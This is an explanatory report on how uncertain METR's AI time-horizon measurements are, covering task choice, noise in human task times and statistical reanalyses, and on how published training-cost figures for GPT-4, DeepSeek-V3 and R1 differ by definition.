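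METR showed that better results can lower a model's estimated 50% time horizon. It changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the results, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% time horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

Several alternatives reduce this problem. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, and others use curves that allow more failures on short tasks. The simplest gives all models the same slope. METR checked each method by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it. The common slope gave the best predictions. It also beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures in Nguyen and Fithian's own tests. For Opus 4.6, a common slope gives a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, almost a third less than the published value.

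The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. METR has published about 15% of its tasks with their solutions, so they may have been in models' training data. Leaving out these public tasks changed the time horizon of most models by 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop could also reflect contamination, but the evidence is weaker than for SWE-bench Verified. Most of it came from RE-Bench's five long tasks in machine learning research, all of them public. The success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6 on one of these tasks, and from 25 or 50% to between 86 and 100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation problems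 elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

The table puts the values for this one model together.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published value, February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
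| Private tasks only and same slope for all models | about 5 h 45 min |

The last value is less than half the published one and only just inside the published interval, but both choices behind it are defensible. According to METR's note, uncertainty from the tasks matters more than uncertainty from the analysis, and most reasonable changes lower the recent 50% values. A forecast that looks slightly too low against METR's published figures may therefore have been right. METR also tried correcting for errors in the human times, which could lower the value for Opus 4.6 further.

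### Running out of long tasks

These choices matter so much for Opus 4.6 because METR had few tasks that the model could not do, and none took people longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Without enough longer tasks, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

TH1 already had this problem with Opus 4.5, for which the upper limit of the interval was 4.4 times the estimated time horizon. TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which brought the upper limit down to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. The upper limit then rose again with Opus 4.6, to more than five times that model's estimate.

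The evidence that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 is stronger than the interval for Opus 4.6 provides alone. The interval's lower limit, 5.3 hours, is about the same as the TH1.1 value for Opus 4.5, so it can hardly rule out that the newer model was no better. But both models attempted the same tasks. If those tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, both values would be too high, and much of the error would cancel in the comparison.

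In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the set were that long. If a model could do exactly half of all tasks of this length, there would still be a 37.5% chance that it could do at most one, or at least four, of five chosen at random.

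A result of "16 hours or more" can show that a forecast of 5 hours was too low, but it can't show whether a forecast of 20 hours was more accurate than one of 100. So the data were least informative about the strongest models, which most forecasts are about.

The record is also incomplete because METR doesn't test every important model, and a test takes at least one to two weeks. In May its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. The longest published time horizon on a given date is therefore the longest among the models METR had finished testing by then.

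### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, TH2, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes them as "getting harder to measure".

The new tasks include some that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones, and some with less clearly defined goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The lengths of the longer tasks are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, since a single attempt at a week-long task takes a skilled person a week. The update therefore relies more on estimated human times to extend the scale.

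Growth remained exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time means about tenfold growth each year. The TH1.1 estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months.

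The shorter doubling time could mean that progress has sped up since January, that the new tasks suit recent models better, or both. A grader could separate these explanations by comparing the same models on both sets of tasks, as METR did in January.

The new scale affects how to grade a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 her median prediction for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. She had started from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and assumed somewhat faster growth than the long-run trend. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought the prediction was much too conservative, though she didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On TH1.1, any outcome above 16 hours would be too unreliable to grade her median.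 If TH2 puts the best model at 40 hours, the outcome is at the top of her range and her median was 40% too low. But she made the forecast before TH2 existed, so part of the error may come from the change of tasks.

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, where no program can check the answer. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week applies only to the kinds of tasks in METR's set, so a forecast about AI research as a whole can't be graded against it directly.

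### Growth rates and single values

The exponential trend has survived each of these revisions. In METR's original paper of March 2025, exponential growth fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The January revision made the fit to the long-run trend slightly less close but left its doubling time at 196 days. The two versions agree partly because METR reused the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. As they point out, release dates play no role in estimating the time horizons, so the statistical model can't have produced the trend by assuming it.

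Growth rates are more stable than single values because many errors affect all models alike. If *d* is a model's release date and *D* the doubling time, exponential growth means

log₂ *h* = *a* + *d*/*D*,

where *a* is a constant. An error that doubles every time horizon adds 1 to *a* and leaves *D* unchanged. This also explains why ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, could vary the treatment of the human times and find that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%, while single time horizons could move by a factor of 2.3.

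Even an error in only the latest value has a limited effect on a doubling time measured over a long period. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came 35 months later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 14.5 hours, the horizon doubled about eight times in that period, or once every 4.4 months. Halving the last value would remove one of those doublings. The doubling time is 4.6 months if the horizon is 12 hours, and 5.0 months if it is the private-task value of 7 hours 11 minutes.

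The exact rate is more sensitive to measurement errors, because some errors affect old and new models differently, as they did in the January revision and in the regularization mistake. The choice of starting year changes the rate more than either revision did. Within TH1.1, METR gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027, respectively.

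## METR's time horizons: the uncertain human times behind them

METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take people. Its statistical model treats these times as exact, but some come from only two or three people, and most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates. Errors in these times lead to errors in the time horizons.

### How a task gets its length

METR pays professionals, mostly software engineers, to attempt its tasks and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four attempts. METR leaves out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For *n* successful attempts, this is the *n*th root of the product of their times. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary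 average is 5 hours.

The geometric mean suits times that vary by multiples, because someone who takes twice as long as normal cancels out someone who takes half as long. Ordinary averages could be used instead. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that they are about 25% higher, and using them would lengthen the time horizons by about the same percentage.

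When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. For some tasks, METR uses the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 lack a usable measured time. The share is 84% (26 of 31) for tasks of eight hours or more and about 20% for shorter tasks.

### How large the errors are

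In March 2026 METR measured the noise in both kinds of length. For tasks that several people had completed, it compared each person's time with the geometric mean. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the true length. For tasks that had both an advance estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore plausibly take anything from 4 to 64 hours.

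Averaging several successful attempts at a task reduces the error. In METR's model, the natural logarithm of a single time has a standard deviation of 0.78 around the true value, and the mean of *n* such logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.78/√*n*. With four attempts, 80% of the averaged lengths would be within a factor of 1.65 of the truth. A researcher's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same scale, so it is less reliable than a single timed attempt. Estimates for the longest tasks may be even less reliable, because METR could check its researchers only on tasks that somebody had completed.

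Even if the errors are random, they don't cancel out among the tasks listed as longest. Some of those tasks really are long, and others are there because somebody overestimated them. Suppose a set contains 40 tasks that take 8 hours and 10 that take 16. A researcher estimates a quarter of the tasks in each group at twice their true length, another quarter at half, and the rest correctly. The list then shows 15 tasks at 16 hours, but 10 of them really take 8.

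Suppose an AI system solves every 8-hour task and no 16-hour task, so its true time horizon is between 8 and 16 hours. It solves two-thirds of the tasks listed as taking 16 hours, so its measured time horizon is above 16 hours. A weaker system avoids most of this error because its success rate crosses 50% in the middle of the list, where overestimated and underestimated tasks are more evenly mixed. METR therefore thinks noise probably inflates the 50% time horizons of the strongest models.

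Noise has the opposite effect on 80% time horizons. If a task listed at 30 minutes really takes 3 hours, a model may fail it and look unreliable on short tasks.

As a simple check, METR capped every task length at 8 hours and refitted the curves. Recent models' 50% time horizons fell by 10 to 15%, but some remained above 8 hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't be the main reason for the long time horizons. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours.

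### Extrapolating back to zero noise

METR also tried a statistical method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Since analysts can't remove the noise already in the task lengths, they add more, see how the result changes, and extrapolate backwards to estimate the result without noise. METR's version has four steps.

1. Set the amount of noise already in the data. For the logarithm of a length, METR used a variance of 0.78²/*n* for tasks with *n* successful attempts and 1.05² for estimated tasks. It assumed no noise in the very short tasks, which it had timed in a different way.
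2. Multiply each length by a random factor whose logarithm has *λ* times that variance. With *λ* = 1, the data contain twice the original noise variance. METR created 200 such datasets for each value of *λ*.
3. Refit the time horizon on every dataset and describe how it changes with the formula *h*(*λ*) = *h*(0) × e^(*cλ*), where *h*(0) is the published value and *c* measures the effect of the noise.
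4. Set *λ* to −1. The total noise variance is 1 + *λ* times the original, so it is zero at this point, and the corrected time horizon is *h*(0) × e^(−*c*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% time horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. By the same formula, doubling the noise variance would raise the uncorrected estimate to almost 19 hours.

The last step is the weak point because it extends the formula into a region without data. The simulation results also varied widely. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range ran from no change to a 150% increase. Overall, METR guessed that noise could account for 25 to 40% of the published value, but it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. At 60%, the true value would be under 5 hours.

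The correction did bring different ways of fitting the curve closer together.

| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% time horizon | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope for all models, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Same slope for all models, private tasks | about 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |

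Noise in the human times may therefore have caused much of the disagreement between the two curves. The choice of tasks still changes the result by about 30%.

A time horizon forecast of 8 hours for Opus 4.6 would be 33% below the published value but 5% above the corrected one. The correction changed the 50% time horizons of models before Opus 4.5 very little, so it matters mainly for forecasts about the newest systems.

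### The reanalysis of November 2026

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, calculated how the uncertainty in the human times affects the time horizons and doubling times. The analysis accounted for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. This made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If the 14% applies on a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6's interval would widen from 5.3 to 66 hours to about 4.7 to 84 hours.

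A change this small is plausible because independent errors partly cancel across more than 200 tasks, and the intervals were already wide because there were few long tasks. Doubling times also barely changed.

Single time horizons shift much more, by a factor of 2.3, when the human times share an error. ErnestScribbler assumed that all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. The shift follows almost directly from that assumption, since doubling every task's length doubles every time horizon, and it doesn't show that METR's times are wrong by that much. An error that large would require METR's whole group to be as unusual on average as a single person often is. That would be very unlikely if METR had drawn a random sample of engineers, but it didn't.

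Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. Suppose a third person in the earlier example gives up after 8 hours. METR would still list the task at 4 hours. If that person would have needed at least 8 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times is at least 5 hours. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but it agrees that including them this way would increase the listed task times.

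The adjustment for failures therefore raises the estimated time horizon, while the SIMEX correction lowers it. Raising Opus 4.6's SIMEX-corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes by 28 to 47% gives 9 hours 46 minutes to 11 hours 13 minutes, not far below the published figure. The two adjustments come from separate analyses and may not combine this simply, but a grader who applied only one could make the estimate less accurate.

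Human failures matter even more when comparing AI systems directly with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post arguing for this comparison, looks for the longest tasks on which an AI system succeeds more often than METR's human participants. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% time horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI system needs a lower success rate to beat them. METR gives these human success rates little weight because it had not given people enough incentive to finish long tasks. If many gave up, AI would appear to overtake people too early.

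ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the estimated lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to those of easy tasks, and progress would be faster than METR's trend suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Errors that look like differences in difficulty

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, analysed the same test results with a different statistical model. METR's curve depends only on a task's length, while Moss also gave each task its own difficulty, because some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others. He estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

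Moss warned that his intervals were too narrow because he had treated the human times as known. METR's public data contain the geometric mean of the human times for each task but not the individual times. He thought the missing uncertainty "could be a big deal".

In a reply, Korenblit described a version of the model that allows for errors in the human times. He had assumed a standard deviation of 0.8 for the logarithm of an estimated time, and raising it to about 1.25 made little difference. Like ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, this result suggests that random errors are not the main threat to the trend.

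The uncertain human times matter more for 80% time horizons. In the discussion under Moss's post, METR's Thomas Kwa compared results for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR's value was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 5 minutes for a task chosen at random. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a third model, whose values for recent leading systems were about twice METR's.

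Barry suspected that some of the differences in difficulty in Moss's model were really errors in the human times. If a researcher lists a four-hour task at one hour, AI systems will fail it more often than other one-hour tasks, and the model will treat it as an exceptionally hard one-hour task. Moss had used a single spread for all tasks, including those with estimated lengths, while Barry had handled the estimated tasks separately.

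All three statistical models used METR's data, yet the highest of these values is more than ten times the lowest. Anyone forecasting an 80% time horizon therefore needs to specify the statistical model as well as the success rate. Otherwise, a forecast of 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 could be four times too high or four times too low, depending on the model used.

### Whose time counts

In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that the human times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. In the project that produced most of the tasks, 140 people made 563 attempts. The first version of the time horizon measure used 97 of those tasks and 286 successful attempts, or about three per task.

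Witkin also objects to how METR paid people. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working more slowly earned them more. METR added two bonuses based on the average time people spent on the task. The bonus for success paid half the hourly rate for that time, and the bonus for the fastest person paid the full rate. Witkin concludes that most people still had a financial reason to go slowly.

The incentive to work slowly is less clear than he suggests. For someone earning $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour brings in $80, while the bonus for being fastest is $320. Slowing down by an hour pays only if it reduces the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With three people competing, each has a one-in-three chance on average, and an extra hour could easily eliminate most of that chance. A fast worker may also be able to spend the saved hour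 on other paid work.

Witkin has stronger evidence that METR's participants lacked context. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also found that on real problems in its own code, its engineers, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times faster than the participants.

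On its page of current values, METR says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take. METR defends them on the grounds that the AI systems also lack the context a professional has in an everyday job. The lengths then describe how long a skilled newcomer would take. That is a reasonable comparison for an AI system that starts each task without background knowledge, but a poor guide to whether AI can replace an engineer who has worked on the same code for years.

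This is a disagreement about the definition, so timing more newcomers would not settle it. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the same forecast would come true 10 to 18 months later if its author meant hours of work by METR's own engineers. The factor comes from one small comparison and may differ for other kinds of tasks.

Witkin expected confidence intervals for the human times to be "enormous". ErnestScribbler's increase of 14% is evidence against this, but only for random variation. If METR's contacts are slower than other engineers, finding that out would require times from a different group of people, because comparing the contacts with one another won't reveal it.

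Some readers answered Witkin by pointing out that other benchmarks show similar growth. Witkin replied on Transformer that many of those benchmarks' task lengths are also guesses and may share the same errors. METR's results from other fields give mixed support. Time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but on visual computer tasks they are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Errors that change the growth rate

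The most common defence of METR's chart is that errors in the human times move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. This is true only if the error is the same factor for short and long tasks. Let *t* be a task's true length in minutes and *L* its listed length, and suppose

*L* = *k* × *t*^(1 + *g*).

Here *k* is an error that applies equally to all tasks, and a positive *g* makes the error grow with task length. A time horizon is a task length, so the same formula converts the true time horizon into the measured one. If the true time horizon doubles every *D* days, the measured one doubles every *D*/(1 + *g*) days, whatever the value of *k*. So the measured doubling time is too short if researchers overestimate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones.

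Kwa, who wrote METR's note on limitations, argued that even this kind of error would have little effect on the long-run trend because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the error grows by a factor of two between the shortest and longest tasks, the listed lengths span 14.3 doublings, and the measured doubling time is only 7% too short. For the same reason, he wrote, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or 3 seconds.

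The argument is weaker for recent growth. METR's economist Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a shared error in their estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. On TH1.1, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the listed lengths are correct near one hour but double the true lengths near five hours, Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 160 minutes. That would be only 1.4 doublings, or one every 6.4 months, almost exactly METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days.

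An error of that size could therefore account for the whole acceleration between these two models. SIMEX would not detect it, because the method assumes estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but METR would need more measured times for long tasks to rule it out.

Witkin thinks METR's chart overstates the pace of progress, because he expects specialists to save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which take everyone a certain minimum. The possible bias that ErnestScribbler named would make the chart understate that pace. Both biases could be present, and the published data aren't enough to tell which is larger.

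Uncertainty about the recent rate makes it harder to choose between forecasting models. Moss found that steady exponential growth and two accelerating curves fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well, even with the human times treated as exact. The average forecast date for a one-month time horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves. Kwa replied that the older results, going back to 2019, would favour exponential or only slightly faster growth.

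Some of the evidence for steady progress depends less on the human times. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each AI system, which depends mainly on which tasks the system solved and has no unit of time. After they shifted and stretched the scale, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The steady rise therefore appears in the test results themselves. We still need human times to convert the scores into hours, and so to say how long a doubling takes.

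That conversion is least certain for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty holds beyond METR's 30-hour limit. If the estimates that Kinniment and colleagues used in TH2 are as noisy as the ones METR checked in March, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take a person between 10 and 160 hours.

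## Training costs: GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

Published figures for the cost of training GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, and all could be correct because they cover different expenses. Forecasters use training costs to predict how large training runs will become and how many companies will be able to pay for them, so anyone grading a forecast has to know which cost it refers to.

### What a training cost can include

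The simplest definition is the rent for the chips during the final training run, the one that produces the released model:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour.

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If the developer owns its chips, the estimated cost is what it would have paid to rent them for the run.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also calculated an amortized cost for developers that own their hardware. Chips stay useful after a training run, so this cost includes only the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose 28% of their value each year because newer chips offer more computing per dollar.

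Buying the hardware outright costs 10 to 100 times as much as the amortized share. The widest definition of training cost covers the whole development programme, including experiments, failed runs and staff salaries.

The best definition of training cost depends on the question. The purchase price shows who can afford to enter the business, and the amortized cost helps show whether a model pays for itself. The cost of the final run alone is closer to what a competitor would spend if it already knew which methods worked.

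### Six figures for GPT-4

The leak of July 2023 put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $63 million. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked text, gives the assumed rent as about $1 per hour for each A100 chip. The leaked number of chips and days gives 54 to 60 million chip-hours, so $63 million works out to $1.05 to $1.17 per chip-hour. According to the same text, by mid-2023 a developer could have done the same training on newer H100 chips for about $21 million. The cost estimate can therefore change by a factor of three depending on the date of the prices and hardware.

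Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million. With the leaked number of chips, their method works out roughly as follows:

1. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.66 and the network by 1.23, which makes about $30,700 per chip. For 25,000 chips that is $770 million, close to their published purchase price of $800 million.
2. Training began in about May 2022, when buyers had been able to get the chips for 1.75 years. At 28% a year, each chip was by then worth about $17,500.
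3. During a run of 95 days each chip lost another 8% of its value, or about $1,470. For all the chips that is $37 million.
4. Electricity, which averages 9% of the total in their sample, brings the cost to about $40 million.

The calculation therefore assigns only 5% of the hardware's purchase price to the run. It leaves out the cost of the data centre building and any loan interest.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated training costs from historical cloud rental prices, as Stanford University's AI Index did in its 2024 report. These estimates were about twice the amortized costs on average, which would put GPT-4 at roughly $80 million. Cottier and colleagues expect the cloud method to overestimate costs because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

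To estimate the full cost of developing a model, they assumed that it takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. The median raises GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Across the four models they studied in this detail, hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total cost and staff most of the rest. At those shares, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

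OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the only figure from inside the company. Asked at a 2023 event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he replied that it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. CTV News quotes him as saying "much more", in reference to "foundational model training". He didn't say whether that included experiments or salaries.

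| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run, rent according to the leak | $63 million |
| Final run, typical cloud rent | roughly $80 million |
| All experiments and training, amortized hardware | $90 million |
| The same with electricity and staff | $140 million to $190 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

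Altman's remark fits the two largest figures best, but it doesn't rule out the others, because each figure is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the 90% range for an amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For GPT-4 this gives $12 million to $160 million, so the final run alone may have cost more than $100 million.

The cloud and amortized methods could be checked on only two models, because developers rarely publish both the hardware they used and the cost of training. For OPT-175B, a Meta model, the training logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model built by a large research collaboration, the cloud method gave about $2 million and the amortized method $0.8 million. The "true" cost they were compared with, $1.2 million, is also an estimate, calculated by multiplying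 the project's €3 million grant by the final run's share of the energy, 37%.

### DeepSeek-V3: chip-hours times two dollars

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and published the chip-hours for each stage of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies these hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China.

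| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are plausible. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that the reported hours imply a utilization of about 23%. That is low, so if anything the run took more chip time than expected. Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost.

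The price is less certain. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, a range Epoch uses for similar chips, the total would be $4.2 million to $8.4 million. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so $2 an hour is not a price it paid.

The technical report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The table also has no entry for staff. During post-training, V3 learned partly from the output of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model.

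Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of building a leading AI model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, compared this to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. Deccan Herald reported the server figure from the same analysis as $1.3 billion, so SemiAnalysis seems to have raised it later.

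These sums are consistent with the $5.6 million because they cover everything DeepSeek does. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which uses them for trading. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, 4% of the estimated total, for less than two months. An estimate for V3's development would have to fall between the $5.6 million and these larger sums, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

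### DeepSeek-R1 and its $294,000

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason at length. It disclosed the cost only in September, in the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. DeepSeek used 101,000 of these hours to train a preliminary model called R1-Zero, 5,000 to create training data and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total excludes earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

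Because R1 starts from V3, the $294,000 covers only the last step of training. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to $5.87 million, 20 times as much. A forecast that a leading reasoning model would cost $2 million to train would look far too high compared with $294,000 and far too low compared with $5.87 million.

The disclosure also allows a rare check on outside estimates. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later disclosed. Its analyst had to guess how many questions and answers DeepSeek used in each training step, and warned that this guess alone could make the estimate twice too high. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left out R1's computing because it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. If the published hours are correct, 512 chips were enough,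 which gives little support to that suspicion.

### Testing the cost trend

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. With cloud rents the factor was 2.5, with an interval from 2.1 to 3.1. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a rent, so the cloud trend is the right one to compare it with. Starting from the leaked $63 million for GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, the trend gives

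$63 million × 2.5^1.75 ≈ $313 million.

This forecast is 56 times V3's cost. The uncertainty in the growth rate hardly matters, because even its lower limit gives $230 million. Starting instead from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million and multiplying by 2.4 per year gives $185 million, or 33 times V3's cost, but this compares an amortized cost with one based on rental prices.

The purchase price of hardware also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Extending that trend from the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware gives a forecast of $4.0 billion by December 2024. If DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, that forecast is too high by a factor of only 2.5.

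| Definition | Trend for December 2024 | DeepSeek | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the final run | $313 million | $5.6 million | a factor of 56 |
| Purchase of hardware | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | a factor of 2.5 |

The miss shrinks from 1.75 orders of magnitude to 0.4. But much of the improvement comes from comparing the $800 million spent on only the chips that trained GPT-4 with the $1.6 billion spent on DeepSeek's whole stock. At the average price that Patel and colleagues' figures imply, $32,000 per chip, V3's 2,048 chips cost about $66 million, which brings the miss back to a factor of 60. A forecast of how much hardware a company needs to own can reasonably count the whole stock, but it should then start from OpenAI's whole stock too.

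DeepSeek-V3 isn't a fair test of the trend, because Cottier and colleagues included only models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. V3 wouldn't have qualified, because Epoch's list has 21 models from 2023 and 2024 above 10²⁵ FLOP, and V3 used a third of that amount. V3 does count against a conclusion people often drew from the trend, that a developer would soon need hundreds of millions of dollars for any competitive model.

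Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4.5 make better tests because they did belong to the leading group. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $62 million. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 using a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and its own estimates of the number of chips and days of training.

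| Model | Trend from GPT-4 | Estimated rent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | $215 million | $62 million |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $370 million | $130 million to $1.2 billion |

The trend is 3.5 times too high for Llama. For GPT-4.5, it is very close to $390 million, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, but a trend value of $150 million or $1 billion would also have fallen inside the range. The range is also too wide to test a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Cottier and colleagues cite. He expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, when OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5.

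Starting from GPT-4 also raises the forecast, because it was the most expensive model in the sample. The interval of 2.1 to 3.1 describes the group's average growth. Individual models scatter much more widely around the trend line, so a miss of 3.5 for one model is weak evidence against the trend.

### Final runs in company accounts

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their research and development spending on computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these totals with their own estimates of the cost of the companies' final training runs, and did the same for OpenAI.

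| Company | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

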